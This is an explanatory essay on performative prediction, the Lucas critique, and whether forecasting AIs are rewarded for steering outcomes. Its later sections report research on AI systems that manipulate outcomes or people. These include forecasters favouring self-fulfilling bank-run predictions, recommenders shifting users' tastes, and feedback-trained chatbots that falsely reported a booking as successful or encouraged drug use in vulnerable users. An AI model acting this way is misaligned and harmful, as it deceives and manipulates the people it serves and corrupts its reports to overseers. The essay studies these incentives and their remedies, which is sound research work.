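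The result assumes that effects are proportional, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect, and that people react only to the interest rates they expect, not to the reasons behind them. The second assumption fails if people think the central bank knows something they don't. A rise in interest rates might then alarm them about inflation, to a degree that depends on the rule they think the bank is following. McKay and Wolf also say their method suits changes in how a central bank responds to shocks better than changes in its inflation target. The government in the Phillips curve example therefore couldn't have used it to predict the effects of permanent 6% inflation.

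In principle, the method needs a different kind of policy surprise for every future period that people think about. McKay and Wolf had two kinds, a short-lived change in interest rates and a more gradual one. They used these to estimate how five alternative policies would have handled one type of economic shock, and could closely imitate all of them except a fixed interest rate. Martin Beraja published a similar method in 2023. McKay and Wolf say it needs less evidence about announcements of future policy but relies on stronger assumptions about how the rest of the economy works.

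A news app or a shop could test far more kinds of surprise than a central bank, because it can vary what it does for thousands of users at a time. But the second assumption might not hold, because users who don't notice an experiment may respond differently than they would to a lasting policy they understood.

### What an AI would need to know

An AI that only extrapolated old correlations would make the same mistake as the analyst, however accurate its forecasts had been. A larger model or more computing power wouldn't fix this, because the two theories of unemployment fit the old data equally well.

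An AI that modelled how people form expectations could avoid the mistake. Lucas recommended estimating how the numbers in the equations change when the policy rule changes. In 1973 he had compared countries and found that changes in demand affected output less where demand was more volatile, presumably because people there had learned to attribute price rises to general inflation. An AI could make such comparisons on a much larger scale, using the history of many countries and what people wrote at the time about their expectations. Its data would certainly include other governments' attempts to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, and the results.

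But modelling expectations is not enough if the model is wrong, as Estrella and Fuhrer's results show. The AI would also need evidence about regimes similar to the one it planned to create, and for some plans there isn't any. No country has yet spent years under a government known by its citizens to choose policies using a superhuman forecaster. People might trust such a government more, or they might suspect a hidden purpose behind every tax cut, and we can't tell which from past data. Models did poorly with unfamiliar interventions in the Freeciv games, which suggests that this kind of extrapolation is still difficult for them.

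The AI could also correct its policy as results came in, without predicting everything in advance. Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* that economists overstated the Lucas critique and so neglected this approach for nearly two decades.

The size of a policy change matters because people can learn more from a large one. Estimates that treat each policy move as a surprise are most credible for moderate interventions over short periods (Wang 2026, *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*). A large and persistent push in one direction is itself evidence that the policy has changed, and people may revise their beliefs. In the early 1980s, for example, the Federal Reserve fought inflation much harder than before, and Hazell and colleagues attribute most of the sharp fall in inflation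 to changed expectations about long-run policy.

Even a small policy change can break a regularity, because whether people notice the change can matter as much as its size. If a government openly announces a temporary tax surcharge, Lucas expects people to save less and keep spending almost as before, so the old relation between income and spending immediately stops holding.

What people need to notice before they change their behaviour depends on why the old relation held. Shoppers can notice that prices are rising by 6% a year without knowing anything about central banks. A government that kept its inflation policy secret would still lose the benefit, because the policy works only while people are wrong about prices. But when a news app gets more people to read a story by moving it up the page, the effect doesn't depend on readers being wrong about anything they can easily check, so that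 relation could last much longer.

Lucas thought unannounced policies were the hardest to evaluate. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence", because responses become predictable only when both sides understand the policy in the same way. This seems too strong for changes that nobody notices. A consumer who doesn't realise that the pattern of their income has changed will go on using the same rule of thumb to decide how much to spend, so the old equation will still predict their spending correctly. Prediction becomes difficult when some people begin to suspect a change. Suppose an AI has used a news app to favour the government for three years, and a newspaper reports it. The AI has plenty of data on how readers respond to an app they trust, but none on how these readers will respond after the report.

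## What does a predictor gain by changing outcomes instead of only learning them?

Lucas treated people's reactions as a problem for the forecaster, but they can also help. A video platform can improve its predictions of what people will watch by studying their tastes, or by pushing them towards a few popular channels so that their choices become easier to guess.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) expressed this problem mathematically and gave a new branch of machine learning its name.

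### How a model changes its own data

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training looks for the parameters that give the smallest average loss, where loss is a measure of how wrong a prediction is, such as its squared error. The standard theory assumes that the data would be the same whichever model people used. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption. They write *D*(θ) for the data that appear once somebody uses a model with parameters θ, and they call *D* the distribution map.

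The distribution map extends the response function from a single public forecast to a whole population, where each person may get a different prediction and may react in more than one way. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. Applicants may also change their finances to get a better score, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this can stop a credit model from working.

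A model's performative risk, PR(θ), is its average loss on the data that it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues use this idea to define two kinds of model:

- A stable model has the smallest loss of any model on the data that it brings about. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.
- An optimal model has the smallest performative risk, when each model is judged on the data that it would bring about itself.

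A company can use the data it already has to test whether its model is stable. It can't use them to test whether the model is optimal, because they don't show how people would respond to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

### When does retraining settle down?

When a model's predictions start to go wrong, companies usually retrain it on the latest data. If the model itself changed the data, the retrained model will change them again.

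Suppose a charity's website predicts the average donation each week and shows the prediction to visitors. The average donation, in pounds, is 10 + *s* × the prediction. If *s* is 0.5, donors give more when they expect others to be generous. If *s* is −1.5, they give much less, because they think the charity doesn't need their money. Each week the charity replaces its prediction with the previous week's average donation. The last column shows what happens if it moves the prediction only halfway to that average.

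| Week | Prediction if *s* = 0.5 | Prediction if *s* = −1.5 | Prediction if *s* = −1.5, with half-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10.00 | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| 2 | £15.00 | £2.50 | £3.75 |
| 3 | £17.50 | £6.25 | £4.06 |
| 4 | £18.75 | £0.63 | £3.98 |
| 5 | £19.38 | £9.06 | £4.00 |

With *s* = 0.5, the fixed point is £20, and each retraining halves the distance to it. With *s* = −1.5, a prediction of £4 would come true, but retraining moves the prediction away from £4, because the error changes direction and grows by half each week. Since donations can't be negative, the prediction would end up alternating between £0 and £10. Moving the prediction only halfway toward each new result stops the charity from overcorrecting, so the prediction reaches £4.

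Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If the parameters change by one unit, the data points move by at most ε on average.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The slope is the rate at which the loss rises or falls as the parameters change.
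- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If the models differ by a distance *d*, their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βε*d*. The best model for each set of data is where the slope is zero, and the slope changes by at least γ for each unit of distance between models, so the two retrained models differ by at most (εβ/γ)*d*. If εβ/γ is less than 1, every round shrinks the difference, and after *k* rounds the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)*ᵏ* times the starting distance.

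For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the charity example, ε is the absolute value of *s*, so the theorem guarantees convergence for 0.5 but not for −1.5. The theorem ignores the direction of the response, which affects whether half-steps work. If *s* were +1.5, a prediction of £10 would lead to £25 and then £47.50, and half-steps would only slow the rise.

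The theorem also fails if any of its conditions is missing. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can swing between two extremes forever, even when people barely respond. Perdomo and colleagues also used real credit records to simulate loan applicants who adjusted their finances to suit a bank's model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly, but didn't settle when they responded very strongly.

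Sometimes no stable model exists, just as no forecast for the small beach could come true. A school can create the same kind of jump by giving extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Even when a stable model exists, it may be very hard to compute if ε is well above γ/β.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both difficulties by choosing at random among several models. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, a random choice among the models it has produced is approximately stable, however people respond. But this means only that no single model would have had a noticeably smaller loss on the data those models brought about. A different model might have led to data that were much easier to predict.

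### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into a part that a company can reduce by learning and a part that it can reduce by steering. If φ is the model in use now and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the new model's average loss on today's data, and ordinary training reduces it. The part in square brackets is how much that loss changes once people respond to the new model. It is negative if their response makes them easier for the model to predict. The target of this kind of steering is predictable behaviour, which perhaps nobody wanted for its own sake.

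For example, suppose a forecaster is so influential that any probability it announces for an event becomes the true probability. Every forecast is then calibrated and stable. If the forecast is *p*, the squared error is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it doesn't, so the average is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.09 for 90%, and zero for 0% or 100%.

While the forecaster has been saying 50%, the event has happened half the time, giving an average squared error of 0.25. On those data, a forecast of 90% would have an error of 0.41. But if the forecaster switches to 90%, the event starts to happen 90% of the time and the error falls to 0.09. The learning part of this new error is 0.41, the error on the old data, and the steering part is −0.32, the change that comes from shifting the outcomes. A forecaster who looked only at past data would never switch to 90%.

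If the forecasts are about individuals, such as whether each viewer will finish a series, a predictor gets the best possible score by pushing each viewer's chance of finishing to either 0% or 100%.

Few forecasters have that much influence. The next table compares this case with two weaker responses.

| Probability of the event after a forecast of *p* | Stable forecast | Its squared error | Optimal forecast | How often the event then happens | Its squared error |
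|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.2*p* | 62.5% | 0.234 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.233 |
| 0.2 + 0.6*p* | 50% | 0.25 | 0% or 100% | 20% or 80% | 0.20 |
| *p* | Any | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | 0 |

When the response is weak, the optimal forecast exaggerates by about three points and gains almost nothing. When the response is 0.6, retraining leads to a forecast of 50%, which has the largest possible squared error. Announcing 0% or 100% would give a lower squared error, even though those forecasts would be wrong by 20 points on average. An outsider who checked their calibration would notice the problem. In the bottom row, an outsider would find nothing wrong with the same check, which helps explain why Perdomo thinks accurate social predictions are often undesirable.

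Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For yes-or-no events and squared error, *L* is 1 and γ is 2, so the limit equals ε. The limit is 20 percentage points in the top row, where the actual gap is about four, and 60 points in the middle row, where the actual gap is 50. So if people respond weakly, a company loses little by retraining without trying to steer.

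### Accuracy and good outcomes

A model can score badly on accuracy because its predictions helped people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon have to return. The hospital gives those patients extra care, and if the care works, they don't come back and the predictions look wrong. Another model predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patients die and the predictions look right. A hospital that judged the models by accuracy alone would prefer the second.

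Kim and Perdomo's *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2023) treats the difference between forecasting and steering as a choice of loss function. Suppose *y* is 1 if a pupil graduates and 0 if not. If a school is scored by squared error, its loss is low when it predicts *y* correctly. If the loss is 1 − *y*, it is low only when the pupil graduates, whether or not the school predicted it.

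In the middle row of the table, somebody who wanted the event to happen would announce 100% and raise its probability to 80%. Somebody who wanted to prevent it would announce 0% and lower the probability to 20%. Their squared errors would be the same.

Kim and Perdomo also proved that a single model can serve many goals, even contradictory ones. The model estimates the probability of each person's outcome under each possible decision, closely enough to find good decisions for any goal on a list. These estimates support causal forecasts, in the sense used for tax cuts and elections. Whoever has the model can choose a goal from the list later without retraining it. If the list included making pupils drop out, a model that a school built to help them graduate could also show which decisions would make them drop out.

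The method needs data from an experiment that assigned decisions at random. It also assumes that a decision changes a person's outcome but not the characteristics the model uses to describe them. This assumption is more plausible for a pupil's past test scores than for a loan applicant's credit record.

A company can also look for a better model by trial and error. It can try slightly different versions, measure each one's loss after people respond, and adjust the model in the direction that lowers the loss. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) describes a method that does this without modeling how the population responds. The method uses small trials to approximate how a change would affect the loss, and it limits how far the model moves in each round.

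Small trials may not lead to the best model. If a forecast of *p* makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*, a forecaster who starts at 55% will find that 60% gives a slightly smaller error and 65% a smaller one still, and will end up at 100%, while one who starts at 45% will end up at 0%. The starting forecast therefore determines whether the event becomes common or rare.

### Performative power

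All of this requires people to respond to the predictor. A small weather website can't change how many people take an umbrella by adjusting its forecasts if hardly anyone reads them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a company can change the people who use its service:

*P* is the largest average distance between what people do now and what they would do after any one of the company's possible actions.

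Suppose a news app could make only two changes to its ranking. One would change each user's daily reading of political news by two minutes on average, and the other by five. The app's performative power would then be five minutes.

Performative power counts changes in both directions. If the second change made half the users read five minutes more and the other half five minutes less, the app's performative power would still be five minutes, even though average reading time would not change. A company with high performative power can therefore change people's behaviour, but it may not be able to move a whole population towards a particular target.

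Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power limits the gain from steering. Compared with training on past data, choosing the optimal model can reduce performative risk by at most 4*LP*, where *L* is defined as before. If a company could change a yes-or-no outcome for at most one person in a hundred, steering could lower its average squared error by at most 0.04, and usually by much less. Hardt and colleagues compare a company with no performative power, which can only learn outcomes, to a seller in a competitive market who has to accept the going price.

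They also studied how competition affects this power. In their simple model, people adapt to a company's rules to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. People will put in only as much effort as the extra value they get from the service compared with the best alternative, so good alternatives reduce the company's power. If two companies offer identical services and people always choose the better deal, neither company has any power in equilibrium. A monopoly has more power, especially when it can set different rules for each person.

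In a related theoretical model, many companies share the users equally. As the number of companies grows, each has less reason to steer users, and together the companies approach a stable predictive model. If they colluded, they could choose the optimal predictive model, as a monopoly would. These results depend on people comparing services carefully and switching freely. Real users often stick to one platform, so a second search engine or video site may reduce the first one's power much less than the theory implies.

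### Measurements from online search

Researchers can estimate performative power without knowing how a company's software works. If they measure the effect of one action the company could take, the company's power is at least that large.

The 2022 paper did this with an earlier study of search advertising by the marketing researchers Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. They had compared advertisements whose scores put them just above or just below the cutoff for the top position. Advertisements in the second position averaged about 23.3 clicks per 1,000 appearances, and moving to the first position added 4.8, an increase of 21%.

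This is a lower bound because a search company can do much more than swap two advertisements. Applying the bound to a whole population also assumes that the advertisements one person sees don't affect what others click on.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment with a browser extension that rearranged ordinary search results before they appeared, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. The rearranging took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google.

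Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual position. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points, well over half of its clicks. Combining a lower position with advertisements and shopping boxes had the largest effect, cutting the top result's clicks by 66%. That figure applies only to searches where Google showed a shopping box, about 3% of the data.

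Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to stable. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, the clicks could therefore support its ranking even if it had started with a different one. Google's ranking still wasn't arbitrary, because its first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did there.

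The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so they don't represent all users. But the European Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain during its case against Google. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service.

The project's website explained the study's purpose to participants, but feedback from a test round showed no sign that they noticed the rearranged results. Knowing in general that a service might be influencing them apparently didn't protect people from changes they couldn't see. Larger changes are harder to hide. An experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. So a platform that wants to keep its users may not be able to use its full power for long.

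Clicks are also easier to influence than many other outcomes. Someone looking for a hotel may have little reason to prefer the first result to the second, unlike a voter with strong reasons to prefer one party. The experiment measured which search results people chose and didn't test whether the pages they visited changed their opinions.

### When the response itself changes

The original theory assumes that the distribution map is fixed, so a company that uses the same model in January and in June would get the same kind of data both times. Lucas's criticism applies to this assumption. In the charity example, *s* might be 0.5 while donors believe the predictions, but fall to zero if they discover that the charity inflates them to raise more money.

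Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions of the theory since 2020 that cover competing companies, people who influence each other through networks, and users who lose trust in a model after inaccurate predictions. In other versions, the population's behaviour depends on earlier models as well as the current one.

Retraining can be more stable when people change their habits slowly. Suppose that each week the average donation moves only halfway from the previous week's level to 10 − 1.5 × the prediction. Ordinary retraining then settles at £4, just as half-steps did when donors reacted at once.

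But memory also makes short trials understate the effect of a change. Suppose *s* is 0.5, the prediction has settled at £20, and the charity raises it to £30 and keeps it there. If donors adjust halfway each week, the average donation will be £22.50 after one week and approach £25 over the following weeks. A company that judged the change by its first week would see only half the effect.

Farina and Perdomo's result on random choice still holds when the data depend on the whole history of models. But it guarantees only stability, so a company can't use the result to work out what would have happened if it had used different models from the start.

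Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from outside influences and the rest responds to the model. If α stays the same, retraining converges for a sensitivity ε of up to γ/((1 − α)β). Suppose half the charity's donors never see its predictions. The limit for ε then doubles from 1 to 2, so the predictions no longer swing ever wider when *s* is −1.5 for the donors who do see them. But the stable prediction now moves whenever the other donors change what they give. Retraining can follow it if their donations change slowly, but if they vary widely from week to week, last week's average will be a poor guide to the next.

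## Would an AI trained only to predict have a reason to steer?

An AI trained only to forecast accurately could still have a reason to steer society. The usual ways of scoring forecasts reward a forecaster for making events more predictable, and some training methods would pass this reward on to the AI. The evidence for this comes from mathematics and small simulations, and there is no good evidence so far that any deployed forecasting AI steers events to improve its score.

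### Why an honest forecast may not score best

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the outcome into a number, such as the squared error. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. Suppose an event has probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*. The expected squared error is

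(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part is zero if the report is honest. The second part comes from chance, and it is the same for every report as long as *q* doesn't depend on *p*. That makes squared error strictly proper. But if the report changes *q*, the forecaster can also reduce the second part by pushing the event towards certainty, which may lower its total expected error even if the report is somewhat dishonest.

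Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%.

| Published chance of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
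|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The first three forecasts are honest, but the fourth has the smallest error of any possible forecast. An AI that chose its forecasts to minimise squared error would announce that a bank run was certain, and would usually be right.

Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only fixed point isn't the best-scoring report. If the response function is smooth but otherwise random, a forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never both honest and optimal.

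For events with two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can make the forecast with the highest expected score as close to honest as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly outcomes respond to the forecast. But the penalty for the same mistake must then be far larger at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. The rule still favours some self-fulfilling forecasts over others, so an almost honest AI might have a reason to prefer a bank run.

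With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, because many different forecasts would earn the same score if they were correct. The forecaster loses little by switching from one of these to another, and the switch can shift the outcome towards probabilities that score better. When the forecast's influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

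To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random response functions with five outcomes and found the report with the lowest expected squared error for each. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, which is like overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of cases, the distance was above 0.138. These simulated forecasters had much more influence than most real ones, since a one-point change in a typical forecast could move the outcome by up to about half a point.

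### When would training reward influence?

A scoring rule that favours influence may have no effect on the AI's behaviour, depending on how the AI is trained. In ordinary supervised training, the software takes each outcome as given and adjusts the model so that its forecast would have been slightly closer. If the newspaper's AI gives a 90% chance of a run and one follows, the software raises the forecast a little. The calculation ignores the possibility that the forecast helped cause the run. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if this kind of training settles, it does so at a fixed point, and that the starting point affects which one.

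Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tries various outputs and makes the ones that earn a higher reward more common. If the AI sometimes forecasts 10% and sometimes 100%, and the newspaper publishes both, the forecasts of 100% will score better on average. Training will therefore favour them, even if nobody intended this and the AI has no concept of a bank.

Developers already use reinforcement learning to train forecasters. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter language model whose reward was the negative of its squared error. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same reward on questions whose answers are already known, so the model's forecasts can't affect the outcomes. But Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that a model may have seen the answers to old questions in its earlier training data.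 This gives developers a reason to train on events that haven't happened yet.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system whose agents search for evidence, make a forecast, and receive a reward once the real outcome is known. If people acted on such forecasts, the training could start to reward agents for influencing outcomes. *FutureWorld*'s method should weaken this effect, because it collects several forecasts of the same event and favours those that score above the group's average. A forecast that made the event more predictable would tend to improve the other forecasts' scores too. A developer who compared forecasts published in different cities would lose this protection.

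An AI could also act on the incentive without being trained on the effects of its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. In one, the AI searches over possible reports, predicts how each would score, and picks the one with the highest predicted score. If it understood how depositors react, it would find the forecast of 100% by itself.

In the second case, an AI learns from historical data and then moves to a setting where people act on its forecasts. On historical questions, a model that reports what it expects and a model that reports whatever will score best give the same answers, so training on those questions can't distinguish between them. Data from years of 2% inflation couldn't distinguish between the two theories of unemployment for the same reason. There seems to be no published test of which kind of model today's forecasting systems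 resemble.

### Hidden incentives

Competition between AIs can also reward influence. If newspapers keep only the AIs with the best records, they may keep some whose forecasts came true because people believed them.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a version of this question in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. They call an incentive to cause this shift hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and experience.

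In their first test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make a bad forecast now so that later ones would be easier.

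The second test used a learner designed to care only about its immediate reward. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. Q-learning, a common method, also produced it in three of five runs, without any competition between models. The Q-learner usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate in rounds when it was also receiving the benefit of having cooperated before, and it wrongly credited that benefit to the current action. Designing an AI to be short-sighted therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore its influence on the future.

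Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which type of article each visitor will click. They programmed visitors to become more interested in the topics they were shown and to return less often if they disliked what they saw. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also shifted visitors' interests more and changed the mix of visitors faster. The result shows how a training method can exploit such reactions, but because the reactions were programmed, it doesn't show how strong they are on real news sites.

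The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving the models between copies of the environment, so that if one model made the future easier to predict, another would benefit. This worked well in the two simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

### Recommenders and chatbots

Recommender systems choose which videos, articles or products to show people. Many aim for engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, but their incentive to steer people is similar to that of an AI trained only to predict, because people with predictable tastes are easier to satisfy.

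Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to be shown. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes. They compared a short-sighted recommender with two that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term results. One of these two was penalised when users' tastes moved away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

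| Recommender | Total engagement | Value of the same items by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by showing people things they wouldn't have valued at all earlier. The short-term one also shifted tastes, though less. The penalty prevented most of the shift and reduced engagement by about 30%.

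Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate users, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice. The training conditions also existed outside the laboratory, since YouTube and Meta had led work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, with significant gains in real-world performance. Those gains could have come from better predictions, changes in users' tastes, or both.

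Deciding which changes to penalise is also hard. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that some people welcome a change in their tastes. A system that tried to keep people's tastes the same would badly serve someone who wants to learn to enjoy opera. On this view, a recommender needs information about which tastes people want to have, and clicks alone may not provide it.

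Language models can learn to influence people in more direct ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small chatbots to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one task, the software for booking tickets returned an error, and users gave poor ratings when told about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

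In a therapy task, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged habits such as drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model. An average over all users could therefore miss this kind of influence.

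These experiments rewarded approval, so they don't show that rewarding accuracy would have the same effect. Chatbots that looked further ahead weren't significantly more harmful, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The experiments had no real users, but their paper cites another study, with real people, in which training on human ratings made language models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right.

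### Removing the incentive

The simplest remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody acts on. A newspaper could lock a random tenth of its AI's forecasts in a safe until the outcome was known, and train the AI on those alone. A forecast in the safe can't cause a bank run or otherwise change the outcome, so the training wouldn't reward the AI for influencing events. But the AI would learn to predict only what happens when nobody sees its forecast, and such predictions may be wrong once the newspaper publishes them. It might also behave differently if it could tell which forecasts were going to be published.

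Another option is to ask for conditional forecasts. Suppose an AI forecasts the chance that each of two traffic plans would succeed if adopted, and a mayor adopts the plan with the higher forecast. Once the mayor has chosen, the forecasts have no further effect on whether the plan works. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct set of forecasts always exists in such cases, even where no single unconditional forecast could come true.

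The AI can still gain by influencing the choice. Say plan A would succeed with probability 50% and plan B with probability 25%. If the AI reports these probabilities honestly, the mayor picks A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the mayor picks B and the error falls to 0.19. Nobody tries A, so nobody discovers that its forecast was wrong. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm used these probabilities in 2010, and proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead such a decision-maker to the best option.

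Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the avoidable part of the error, (*p* − *q*)², so that the AI gains nothing from choosing an easier plan. This requires an estimate of *q*, which takes at least two outcomes for each plan tried. Twenty similar towns acting on the same forecasts could provide that estimate, but a national election happens only once. The mayor could instead reward the AI for how well the chosen plan turned out. The mayor would then have to specify how much each outcome was worth, and the AI would no longer be rewarded for prediction alone.

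Hudson instead uses two AIs and scores each by its rival's error minus its own. If both report 20% for A, the mayor picks B and both score zero. But either could do better by reporting the true 50%. If the mayor believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, the mayor then picks A. The honest AI's expected error is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so the honest AI's expected score is 0.09. Steering the mayor towards a plan that is easier to predict gives an AI no advantage, because it makes the rival's task easier too.

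Hudson proved that if the AIs have the same information, then in every equilibrium the mayor picks the best plan and the forecasts for that plan are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so the right incentive is unlikely to arise by accident. The forecasts for rejected plans may still be wrong.

Hudson also tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately rewarded influence. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. One version randomly varied the model to produce two different forecasts,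 imitating AIs with different information. It worked at least as well as the version with identical forecasts, but Hudson's proof doesn't cover it. None of the experiments used real-world data.

Conditional forecasts also need to describe the response to them completely. If the mayor picks plan A but the forecast affects how much money the plan gets, the AI can still influence the result through the budget. Hudson suggests describing the options in more detail and shows that a decision-maker can search a very long list of them efficiently. That may be practical for one mayor who receives a private forecast, but a public forecast of a bank run can change what every depositor does, and no list of options is likely to cover all their reactions.

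## Can a society be steered without a long-range forecast?

In feedback control, an actor measures the gap between the outcome and a target, acts, and measures again. Somebody adjusting a shower does this when they turn the tap, feel the water and turn it again, without calculating how the pipes will respond. Feedback control is the strongest reply to the objection from reflexivity, because an actor who can keep correcting may not need to predict people's reactions accurately.

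### The simplest controller

Suppose a city wants to cut the number of cars entering its centre from 100,000 a day to 80,000 by charging drivers. It expects each £1 to keep 4,000 cars away, but the true figure is 2,000. The city starts with a charge of £5, and traffic falls by 10,000 instead of 20,000. It adds £2.50 to close the gap, which removes another 5,000 cars. After three more adjustments like this, the charge is £9.69 and traffic is only 625 cars above the target.

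Let *b* be the true effect of one unit of action and *B* the effect the actor believes it has. To close a gap *g*, the actor takes *g*/*B* units of action, which move the outcome by *b* × *g*/*B*. The remaining gap is therefore (1 − *b*/*B*) × *g*. The table shows what happens for different true effects if the city keeps using 4,000 as *B*. A negative gap means traffic is below the target.

| Cars that £1 really keeps away | Gap multiplier | Gap after one round | After two | After three |
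|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 400 | 0.9 | 18,000 | 16,200 | 14,580 |
| 6,000 | −0.5 | −10,000 | 5,000 | −2,500 |
| 8,000 | −1 | −20,000 | 20,000 | −20,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | −30,000 | 45,000 | −67,500 |
| −2,000 (the charge attracts cars) | 1.5 | 30,000 | 45,000 | 67,500 |

The gap shrinks whenever *b* is between 0 and 2*B*, which means the city must know which way the charge works and the effect must be less than twice what the city believes. A cautious city can take small steps by assuming a large effect.

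People's reactions could defeat this method by making the charge less effective, but not merely by making the city's forecast wrong. If each £1 cut traffic by only 400 cars, the charge would have to reach £50, and voters might not accept that. Surprise inflation, the policy tool in the Phillips curve example, loses its whole effect once people expect it. Feedback could reveal that loss but not prevent it.

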